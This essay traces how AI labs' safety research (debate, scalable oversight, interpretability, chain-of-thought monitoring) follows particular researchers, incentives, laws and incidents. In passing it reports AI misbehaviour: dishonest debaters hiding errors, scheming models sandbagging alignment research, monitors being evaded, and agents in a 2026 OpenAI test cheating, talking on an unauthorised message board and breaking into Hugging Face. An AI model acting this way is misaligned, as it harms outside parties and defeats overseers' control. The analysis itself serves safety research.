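In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei, all then at OpenAI, proposed training two AIs to argue with each other in front of a human judge. Each AI answers a question, the two take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which one said the most true and useful things. The judge may know much less than either AI, but training rewards an AI only for winning, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. The method works only if it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

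The argument that this could work comes from complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory different problems require. Imagine replacing the human judge with a simple program, H, that can do only fairly short calculations. On its own, H can solve easy problems. If an AI gives it an answer, H can also deal with problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, like a sudoku. In a debate, Alice tries to convince H that the answer to a question q is yes, and Bob tries to stop her. Alice can win if:

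there is an x₁ such that, for every y₁, there is an x₂ … such that H(q, x₁, y₁, x₂, …) = yes

The x's are Alice's statements and the y's are Bob's, so the formula means that Alice has an opening that leads to a win whatever Bob says. With perfect debaters and enough rounds, a suitable H can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving them directly would take an extremely long time.

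For example, suppose Alice says there are 78,500 primes below a million, when there are 78,498. Bob makes her divide her total between the lower and upper halves of the range. At least one of her two figures must be wrong, and Bob points to it. She divides that half again, and after about 20 divisions they disagree about a single number. The judge has to check that Alice's figures add up at each step and whether that one number is prime, but never has to count the primes.

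Irving and colleagues presented this as an analogy, because real AIs aren't perfect debaters and people aren't reliable programs. In their only experiment, which was very simple, the judge was a small image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters chose the pixels.

### Debate at OpenAI and DeepMind

Complexity theory was closer to Christiano's training than to Irving's. According to LawZero's short biography *Geoffrey Irving*, Irving had worked on computational physics, on animated films at Pixar, and on a Google Brain project that used neural networks to prove theorems. Yet of the three men, only Irving kept returning to debate, the subject of their joint paper. Christiano turned to mathematical explanations of networks at ARC, and Amodei's company became known for interpretability.

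While at OpenAI, Irving hired Beth Barnes, who tested debate with people instead of AIs. Irving described the experiments in a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. The debaters argued about physics problems before a judge who didn't know the answers. Barnes found and fixed several flaws in the rules, but she couldn't fix one, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater could make an argument so complicated that neither side knew where the mistake was. The honest debater could say only that there was probably a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest one could reply that an honest opponent ought to be able to find it.

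Barnes and Christiano published reports on this work in 2020. Christiano then left to found ARC, and Barnes later joined him there. OpenAI doesn't appear to have run a large debate programme since, though it has used parts of the idea. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Leike and colleagues trained a model to criticise code. The model helps people judge another AI's work, but no opponent challenges its criticisms.

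Irving went to DeepMind, where he led a team on scalable alignment and worked on Sparrow, an early chatbot. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) addressed a weakness in the 2018 theory, which assumed that an honest debater could carry out an astronomically long calculation. Under the new rules, the honest debater can win with a feasible amount of work, even against an opponent with far more computing power. In exchange, the debaters must write out a complete argument that a person could check, rather than going straight to the point in dispute.

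Sparrow also affected Irving's views. The team had trained it to answer factual questions without making racist remarks. When they trained it to write poetry too, its answers were still acceptable, but it readily wrote horribly racist poems. Irving told 80,000 Hours that experiences like this made him doubt that good behaviour will carry over to much more capable AI. He and Amodei had already disagreed about this at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. His enthusiasm for theory, which he sees as one way to study systems nobody can test yet, therefore came partly from work he did after becoming a research leader.

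Google DeepMind kept working on debate after Irving left in 2024. Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras, his co-authors on the 2023 paper, stayed and continued to publish with him. In 2026, DeepMind's oversight team was still spending most of its effort on debate, despite the disappointing experimental results it had reported two years earlier.

### Debate at the UK AI Security Institute

Irving next joined the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models and researches ways to make them safer. He wrote in *Why I joined AISI* that he moved because coordination was important and under-resourced, and he later told 80,000 Hours that policy was his main reason. Going by his stated reasons, he didn't move to find support for debate, but debate soon became prominent there.

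When UK AISI's alignment team published its agenda in May 2025, its first focus was using scalable oversight to train honest AI. Irving also co-wrote *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines how a developer might argue that an AI trained through debate was safe. The developer would have to show that the AI had learned to debate well, that good debating produced correct answers, that the AI would behave similarly after release, and that being right most of the time was safe enough.

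The second of these steps fails if obfuscated arguments can win. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues tried to solve this by giving the two sides different jobs. Suppose Alice claims that a large computer program she wrote works. She divides this claim into smaller ones, such as that each part passes its tests. Bob only has to estimate the probability that each smaller claim is true. Alice then picks a claim whose estimate she thinks is too high or too low, and they debate it in the same way.

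If Alice has hidden a bug so well that neither of them can find it, Bob can give her claims low probabilities. She can't show that any particular estimate is unreasonable, so on average she loses. Bob no longer has to locate the bug, which was impossible in Barnes's experiments. But he can also defeat correct arguments whose conclusions would change if the probabilities changed slightly. An earlier version of the paper defined this condition wrongly, which caused an error in its main theorem. Three of the co-authors, all at American universities, found and corrected it.

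Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, then asked how much of a debate the judge has to read. Suppose Alice writes down the result of every step in a calculation, and Bob points to a step he thinks is wrong. For a calculation with s steps, the number of bits (yes-or-no pieces of information) the judge needs is at most:

log₂(s) + 3

If the calculation has about a million steps, Bob needs 20 bits to identify one. The judge then reads three more bits, for that step's two inputs and its result, which makes 23 in total. Doubling the length of the calculation adds only one bit. This assumes the judge never gets that last check wrong.

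People sometimes make predictable mistakes that a debater could exploit. According to Irving, both UK AISI's safety case and Anthropic's research agenda identify systematic human error as a weak point of debate. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) makes a similar criticism in its title.

### What the Alignment Project asked for and what it funded

The best evidence of Irving's influence is the Alignment Project, a fund that UK AISI launched in July 2025 to pay for research elsewhere. In the fund's list of research questions, UK AISI said it had described some areas, such as scalable oversight and debate, in more detail than others largely because its own teams or collaborators had worked on them. Its staff's earlier work had therefore influenced what it asked other people to study.

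UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* lists improving debate first among the questions for that field. Most of its ten suggested problems concern the version of debate with Alice's claims and Bob's probabilities. The alignment team also included people with suitable training, such as Simon Marshall, who has a doctorate in quantum computing and mainly studies how complexity theory can help with alignment. He co-wrote the 2026 paper on how much a judge has to read.

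The grants look more varied than the questions. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, more than 800 applicants competed for the first round, and the fund's total reached £27 million. UK AISI described three of the 60 winning projects: Bengio's Scientist AI, one that applies the economics of incentives to AI, and one that tries to make the results of training more predictable. None is mainly about debate. UK AISI chose these examples to show the fund's range, so debate may be more common among the other 57. But the three examples suggest that a funder with a favourite method can pay for very different ones if outsiders propose them.

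OpenAI, where research on debate began, contributed £5.6 million. In the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, OpenAI's Mia Glaese said the field needs "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches". A lab can therefore support research that its leaders don't prioritise, and a count of the lab's papers wouldn't include that research.

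Research on debate has spread rather than simply moving with Irving. It faded at OpenAI, continued at Google DeepMind without him, and became prominent at UK AISI after he arrived. It has also reached places where he never worked. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), for instance, came from a collaboration with Australia's AI safety institute.

### Jan Leike's question stayed the same

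Leike started as a theorist, with a doctoral thesis (2016) on the theory of general reinforcement learning agents. By 2017 he was at DeepMind working on experiments, including the gridworlds, and that year he also co-wrote the paper on learning from human preferences. Someone who had read only his thesis would probably have expected him to do more theoretical work.

The next year, Leike and colleagues set out a longer plan in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). It would extend RLHF to work that people can't easily judge, by training agents to help them evaluate it. Someone judging a long computer program might use one agent to summarise it and another to look for bugs. Those tasks are easier than writing the program, so people can train the helper agents first.

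This plan predicts Leike's later work much better than his thesis does. At OpenAI, which he joined in 2021, he worked on models that criticise other models' answers and on an automated alignment researcher. In May 2024 he left OpenAI and joined Anthropic, where his team studies scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization, resistance to jailbreaks, and how to align an automated alignment researcher. Throughout, he has studied how to train AI to follow people's intentions on tasks that people find hard to evaluate.

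Irving went the opposite way, from simulating physics to proving theorems about debate. In both cases, the doctorate was a poor guide to whether the researcher would prefer theory or experiments.

Leike's line of research spread too, but his part in that is harder to judge. DeepMind continued to train models with human feedback after he left, and its safety team later made amplified oversight one of its main priorities. OpenAI kept the goal of an automated alignment researcher. Anthropic had published Constitutional AI well before it hired him. All three labs needed some way to supervise increasingly capable models, so they might have done similar work without him.

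Leike is more likely to have brought weak-to-strong generalization with him, because his OpenAI team had introduced its version only five months before he left. But the topic doesn't dominate Anthropic's publications. Recent articles on its Alignment Science Blog cover models that sabotage code, blind spots in AIs that monitor other AIs, and a way to control which knowledge a model can use. One 2026 article is closer to Leike's interests, since it tests training methods meant to stop a scheming AI from deliberately doing poor alignment research.

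### Interpretability after Chris Olah

Olah has worked on interpretability at all three of his employers. At Google, he co-wrote *Feature Visualization* (2017), which shows what a chosen part of a vision network responds to by generating images that strongly activate it. At OpenAI, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues wrote *Zoom In* (2020), which traces how these parts work together. In one network, for example, detectors for windows, car bodies and wheels combine into a detector for whole cars. At Anthropic, his team applied the same approach to language models.

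This line of research moved with Olah, as did some of his colleagues. Shan Carter, a co-author of *Zoom In*, helped write a recruitment notice for interpretability researchers in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). The notice describes the field as small but fast-growing. Interpretability also spread through people Olah had worked with, such as Neel Nanda at Google DeepMind.

OpenAI seems to have published little on interpretability for about two years after Olah's team finished its work on vision models. Then Bills, Cammarata and colleagues published *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They had GPT-4 write an explanation of what each neuron in GPT-2, a much older model, responded to. They tested each explanation by using it to predict when the neuron would activate, and most explanations did badly. Two of Olah's former co-authors, Nick Cammarata and Gabriel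 Goh, worked on the project, so the lab had kept some of its expertise after he left. Sutskever and Leike, who were not interpretability specialists, were also among the paper's senior authors.

In June 2024 Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues published *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, which describes an autoencoder with 16 million features that they trained on GPT-4. Sutskever and Leike were co-authors again, but both had left OpenAI the month before. Counting papers by date would credit this one to Pachocki's time as chief scientist, even though the research was done under Sutskever. Such delays between research and publication could easily distort any comparison of a lab before and after someone leaves.

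OpenAI's next major interpretability project, announced in November 2025 in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), used a different method. Leo Gao was again the first author of the paper, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). He and his co-authors trained networks that would be easier to understand by forcing most of the connections to be zero, whereas Anthropic's researchers had mostly tried to make sense of existing networks.

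They then looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could do a particular task. One task was to close quoted text in a computer program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. On average, the circuits in the new networks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted text equally well. Disabling only the parts in a circuit made the network much worse at the task, which showed that it depended on them.

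The main problem with the method is its cost. In a forum post also called *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a member of the OpenAI team said the circuits were often simple enough to draw on a whiteboard, but the method was probably too expensive for training a frontier model. The team has also tried linking a sparse network to an existing ordinary one, so that researchers could use the sparse network to study the ordinary one. VentureBeat quotes OpenAI as calling mechanistic interpretability "a very ambitious bet".

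*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) followed up on the new method by examining single connections rather than whole circuits. A substantial fraction of the nonzero connections had an understandable role, far more than in ordinary networks.

After Olah left OpenAI, other people there revived interpretability with some help from his former colleagues. They did this first under Sutskever and then under Pachocki, so the work didn't need a chief scientist from that field. But it became less central to OpenAI's plans than it was to Anthropic's. Losing a specialist may therefore affect how important an approach is to a lab more than whether the lab pursues it.

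### People don't move at random

Researchers often leave because their employer has lost interest in their work, and they tend to go where someone has offered to support it. If a lab has already decided to cut a programme, it will publish less on that subject whether or not the programme's leader stays. If the new employer already wanted to expand in that area, it would probably have published more under someone else too. Both changes make the leader's influence look greater than it is.

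Researchers usually choose when to leave a lab and where to go, which makes it hard to separate the effect of their move from the effect of conditions at each lab. OpenAI's managers had been refusing Leike's team computing power for months before the team closed, so its research would probably have suffered even if he had stayed. Olah left OpenAI to start a company with people who agreed to make interpretability central. Anthropic's large interpretability programme shows what he could do with their support, but not what he would have achieved at a lab whose leaders were indifferent. The study of star scientists who died avoids this problem because those scientists did not choose to leave.

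The closest equivalent is Irving's departure from UK AISI in 2026. He told 80,000 Hours that he left because it was better for his partner to be back in the United States. Unlike Leike's departure, this doesn't suggest that his employer had stopped supporting his research.

But Irving's views on research influenced what he did next. He co-founded Resolution, a nonprofit that plans to study scalable oversight alongside several other mostly theoretical approaches. Its founders considered joining an AI lab but decided against it, partly because they thought the labs' safety research had narrowed to a few approaches, most of them experimental. They initially hoped to raise $100 million to $150 million, and Resolution has since announced a $160 million grant from the funder Coefficient Giving. If Resolution publishes a lot about debate, that will be partly because the funder chose to pay for this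 kind of work.

Irving also took colleagues with him. Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, both from UK AISI's alignment team, are among Resolution's founders, and other members of the team have joined. If debate research declines at UK AISI, it will be hard to tell whether the cause is losing its chief scientist or losing so many of the people who did the work.

In February 2026 UK AISI said that the Alignment Project would open a second round of applications that summer. In a later notice on *The Alignment Project*, it says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. UK AISI gives no reason for the change, which could be due to the departures, the budget or a new plan. Its papers also don't yet show whether research follows the person who leaves. The July 2026 version of the paper on obfuscated arguments lists Irving under Resolution,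 but he did the work while he was still at UK AISI.

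## What else could explain a lab's choice of safety research?

A budget cut could explain the change in UK AISI's grants just as well as Irving's departure. AI labs' choices of safety research also depend on the need for products that sell, which methods work on current models, what the law requires, and what has gone wrong and needs a response. Labs may also have hired leaders who already agreed with them. Each of these explanations leads to different predictions from the theory about leaders' backgrounds.

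### Research that pays

Delaney and colleagues sorted the labs' 80 safety papers by approach and considered how each approach could improve a company's reputation among customers and possible recruits, its ability to comply with regulation, and the usefulness of its products. If these gains decide what labs study, labs with very different leaders should favour the same approaches and neglect those whose benefits come slowly.

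Researchers first developed RLHF as a safety technique, but it also makes chatbots less offensive, less likely to explain how to commit a crime and much better at working out what a user wants, so a company with no interest in catastrophic risk would still use it. RLHF belonged to the largest category in the count, and a leader's experience with it does little to explain why that category was the largest.

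The commercial explanation also fits some of the smallest categories. Only one paper was about "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a flaw, such as deceptiveness, so they can study it. Delaney and colleagues thought such work could alarm the public and encourage new regulation. It could also make a company easier to sue, by proving the company knew about a danger. Two papers were about systems designed to be safe from the start, which would not help current products and might be less capable than ordinary models.

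Corporate incentives explain interpretability research less well. Most customers never notice it, and it improves products only indirectly. It might even hasten rules that force companies to explain their models' decisions, although a company ahead in interpretability would find those rules easier to meet. It also impresses the technical staff that labs want to hire. But these incentives apply to every lab, and Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers. Delaney and colleagues suggested that Anthropic's values and history might explain the focus on interpretability better than general corporate incentives do.

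Debate is another exception. Google DeepMind's oversight team kept working on it, although Delaney and colleagues expected companies to do less on speculative methods such as debate and concentrate on ones they could use soon, such as RLHF. Some of the team had worked on the theory of debate with Irving, so staff specialties explain the choice better than profit does.

Delaney and colleagues left companies' values out of their analysis. They acknowledged that reducing large-scale risks was an important motive for founding all three labs, but couldn't tell how that motive would affect the choice between, say, robustness and interpretability. They also thought the labs might become more interested in profit as the stakes grew. Their analysis therefore describes what commercial incentives alone would produce and doesn't test whether leaders matter.

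Strauss and colleagues argue that business incentives increasingly shape the labs' research, giving companies reasons not to study harms that could hurt sales or attract regulators. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes areas such as persuasion, misinformation, and medical or financial uses. But the figure for universities, which don't sell chatbots, was only 6%. Universities may neglect these areas for a different reason, since they can't see how people use commercial systems. Still, the small gap is weak evidence that profit explains the neglect.

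### Methods that become available to everyone

Labs may also choose the same research because a new method has become possible. In that case, labs with different leaders should adopt the method at about the same time, and drop it at about the same time if it stops working. If leaders' backgrounds matter more, the labs whose leaders know the method best should adopt it earlier or keep using it longer.

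Chain-of-thought monitoring mostly fits the first pattern. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* has 41 authors, including at least five each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and one of its three senior authors is from each lab. Among the 41, Legg had worked on the theory of intelligent agents, Dragan on robots, Nanda on interpretability, Irving on debate and Bengio on probability. Once models began writing down their reasoning, researchers from all these backgrounds could see the value of reading it.

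But the authors were giving their own views, not their employers'. They asked developers for commitments that require more than a signature, such as measuring how well monitors can read each model's reasoning and publishing the results. A developer might even go back to an earlier version of a model if training made it harder to monitor. A record of which labs had taken these steps would be much better evidence of their priorities than the author list.

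The opportunity may now be shrinking for every lab, because newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes three ways monitoring can fail. The written reasoning may omit the information a monitor needs, it may include that information but be hard to follow, or it may be clear and the monitor may still draw the wrong conclusion. The researchers consider the first especially serious because even a better monitor can't find missing information.

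Researchers have trained models to be easier to monitor. This helped whether or not a model's reasoning had become less informative, but the researchers don't yet know whether the gains would survive further training or a model's attempts to evade the monitor. OpenAI's policy has been to avoid training the reasoning directly. If Pachocki's background matters, OpenAI might be slower than its rivals to try this training. If technical opportunity matters more, the labs would probably adopt it at about the same time, once it works well enough.

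Researchers at several labs are also interested in how reinforcement learning spreads unwanted behaviour. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Four of its seven authors, including lead author Teun van der Weij, work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. The others work at OpenAI, Anthropic and the research nonprofit Redwood Research.

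*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), from a few weeks earlier, takes up a similar question using the Price equation, which biologists use to study evolution. In its simplest form, the equation is:

change in the trait's average = Cov(w, z) / average w

For each answer a model might give, z is 1 if the answer has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the factor by which training multiplies the answer's probability. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when answers with the trait tend to have a higher w. Suppose half of a model's answers are flattering, and training multiplies the probability of each flattering answer by 1.2 and of every other answer by 0.8. The covariance is 0.1 and the average w is 1, so the share of flattering answers rises from 50% to 60%.

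This can happen even if nobody rewards flattery, because the flattering answers may have been more accurate. In a toy experiment, the researchers rewarded only the quality of a system's actions and varied how common an unrelated trait was among the good ones. The trait spread when it went with quality and declined when it went with poor work, and the equation closely matched the change. A trait couldn't spread if none of the actions displayed it.

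The leading labs all use reinforcement learning, so they all have a reason to study this, whatever their leaders used to work on. But van der Weij's paper is only slight evidence about what the labs have chosen to fund, because OpenAI and Anthropic had just one author each, and a note on the paper attributes the research agenda to the Apollo authors alone.

The idea of an automated alignment researcher has also spread from one lab to another. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) cite Leike and Sutskever's 2023 plan for OpenAI in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, but they did their work in an Anthropic fellowship programme. They used Claude to build AI agents that looked for ways to train a model out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. The agents' best methods did better than those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight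 hours each.

One possible explanation is timing, since AI had become capable enough for the idea to work, which gave every lab the same opportunity. Another is that people who already believed in the idea brought it with them. Jan Hendrik Kirchner had co-authored OpenAI's weak-to-strong paper, and Leike had moved to Anthropic.

### What laws and outsiders require

If law explains a lab's safety research, every company the law covers should do the same minimum of research, whoever is in charge. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. To comply, a company needs ways to test its models for dangerous abilities and detect incidents.

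A lab led by a roboticist would therefore have to do some of the same safety evaluations as a lab led by a physicist. Neither law requires a company to study interpretability or debate, so both leave much of the choice of research to the lab's leaders. Regulators can also promote a safety method without intending to. For example, Europeans' right to have their personal data erased encouraged research on unlearning, which might also remove a model's knowledge of how to build biological weapons.

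Even when the law requires a test, a lab may influence its design. Delaney and colleagues suggested that labs might want to develop evaluations themselves to shape what regulators later expect. The resulting tests could suit how the labs work, or they could look rigorous but be easy to pass.

The outside organisations that OpenAI lets assess it from inside the company have less formal power, since the arrangement is voluntary and doesn't oblige OpenAI to pursue any particular line of research. But they bring their own specialties. Goodfire, for example, is an interpretability company, so OpenAI can get an interpretability specialist's view of its models even if its chief scientist isn't one.

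Investigators can also demand evidence after something goes wrong. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reported that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, and that other states' attorneys general had asked it to preserve internal documents. Such demands give a lab a strong reason to keep good records and respond quickly to warnings, but much less reason to prefer one research method over another.

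### What OpenAI changed after the break-in

If incidents drive a lab's safety research, that research should shift towards whatever went wrong, even under the same leaders. The July 2026 break-in is a useful test of this because Pachocki and Chen kept their jobs. The break-in happened while OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, using weaker safeguards than its products have.

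OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies four problems in how the agents behaved: they cheated, kept trying when a task seemed impossible, communicated without permission and adopted goals from one another. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised.

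OpenAI's new alignment work closely matches these problems. The company is expanding its use of automated graders that check how a model completed a task and reward it for stopping safely or asking for help when the task is broken. It is also building training exercises that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents and to stay within their original permissions during long tasks. These exercises use reinforcement learning, which Pachocki knows well, but the break-in explains the choice of topics much better than his background does.

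According to OpenAI's technical report on the break-in, many of the methods were in development well before it, and the company is now applying them more broadly. The break-in seems to have changed the speed and scale of the work more than its direction.

OpenAI paused two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also moved staff to security and safety. In September, Chen said the company had shifted between 5% and 10% of its computing resources from training to safety, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an interview in MIT Technology Review. A temporary shift would be weaker evidence of OpenAI's priorities than a permanent one. Still, Chen was describing resources the company had already moved, whereas it did not meet its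 earlier pledge to the Superalignment team.

OpenAI also expanded chain-of-thought monitoring, Pachocki's "primary bet". Before July it had monitored many training runs and most use of coding agents by its staff, but not the tests that led to the break-in. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. So the incident may have determined which problem OpenAI worked on, with part of the solution coming from methods it already favoured.

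OpenAI had evidence that monitoring would have helped. It concluded that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved those monitors using what it learned from the investigation, which no monitor could have drawn on at the time. This result therefore doesn't show how well they would detect a different kind of attack.

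The staff's first reactions fit Dearborn and Simon's finding that managers see problems through their own specialty. On July 5 the security team began responding to an outage the agents had caused. The team removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the server, which incidentally wiped the message board, but didn't understand what the board revealed about the agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* states that the company also saw the later break-in mainly as a security issue at first, and only afterwards as a result of misaligned behaviour.

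A simpler explanation for the July 5 security response, though, is that its leaders didn't know another team had seen agents using the message board in late May. Without that information, people from any specialty could have missed the danger.

People can disagree about what research an incident calls for even when they have all the facts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, objects that OpenAI treats the problem as "mostly prosaic". Better graders, monitors and security may be enough if OpenAI is right, but if Mowshowitz is right, OpenAI might also have to rethink how it trains its models. A leader's background could influence which view they find more convincing.

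The break-in also changed one of the commercial incentives. In 2024, Delaney and colleagues found no papers on the dangers of AIs interacting with one another. They didn't expect companies' incentives to study the subject to grow much stronger, partly because it may be unclear who is to blame when several companies' systems cause harm together. In the break-in, all the agents belonged to OpenAI, so it couldn't share the responsibility with another developer. It has since made the problem one of its alignment priorities.

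Sabin reported that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents soon afterwards. The companies' responses could help show why labs choose the safety research they do. If all three companies developed much the same training and monitoring, the incidents would probably be the reason. If Anthropic instead relied mainly on interpretability while OpenAI relied on monitoring, the labs' existing specialties would matter more.

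### Leaders who already agreed

A lab may choose a leader whose background suits the direction it is already taking. If so, we would expect the lab to start moving in that direction before the appointment. This fits the timing at OpenAI, which had taken up reasoning models before it promoted Pachocki, and at Google DeepMind, which had taken up amplified oversight before it appointed Dragan.

But a lab can't choose a leader for decisions that nobody foresees. Google DeepMind could have hired Nanda because it wanted more interpretability research, but it could hardly have known that his team would later cut back its work on sparse autoencoders. Such responses to new developments are a better test of a leader's influence than inherited programmes are. In Nanda's case, though, the decision went against his earlier specialty.

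Concern about AI risk may also shape both a leader's career and the lab's priorities. In 2016 Amodei, Olah and Christiano co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with others. Delaney and colleagues later used its list of research problems to draw up their categories. Amodei and Christiano published their work on learning from human preferences the following year. Their experience with human feedback may therefore have come from their interest in safety. Counting it only as technical background could lead you to credit their skills for a choice they made out of concern about risk.

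Concern about risk seems to be a better guide to whether someone makes safety their main work than to which approach they choose. Amodei, Christiano and Irving were all concerned enough about advanced AI to write a paper on debate together, but they later favoured different methods. Bengio and LeCun work in the same field but disagree about the danger, and only Bengio founded a lab devoted to safety.

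### Whether, how much and which method

A leader's technical background probably has little effect on whether a lab does safety research at all. The founders' concerns, the law and the lab's reputation give it reasons to do some, and RLHF would be worth doing just to improve the product.

A research leader's background also seems to have little effect on how much safety research a lab does. That depends on who controls the computing power, how much pressure the lab faces from competitors, and whether something has recently gone wrong. A research leader can argue for more, but their rank and persuasiveness will usually matter more than whether they once worked on interpretability or reinforcement learning.

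Technical background can most influence a lab's choice of method, especially when an approach won't produce useful results soon, no law requires it and no recent incident has made it urgent. Interpretability, debate and entirely new AI designs all fit this description, and in these areas labs' research most resembles the earlier work of particular people. Those people are often specialists below the top leader, such as Olah at Anthropic or Irving's former colleagues at Google DeepMind. Background could also affect how a lab uses a method its rivals also have, such as how strictly it avoids training a model's reasoning.

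Automation could reduce the influence of a leader's background. When Chen and colleagues gave their AI research agents ideas from human experts to start from, the results didn't improve. If labs let such agents try many methods and keep whichever scores best, a leader's preference for a familiar technique will matter less. But all ten failures that Chen and colleagues studied already had public tests. Somebody still has to decide which failures to work on, and how to judge progress on problems like scalable oversight, where people can't easily tell whether an answer is right.
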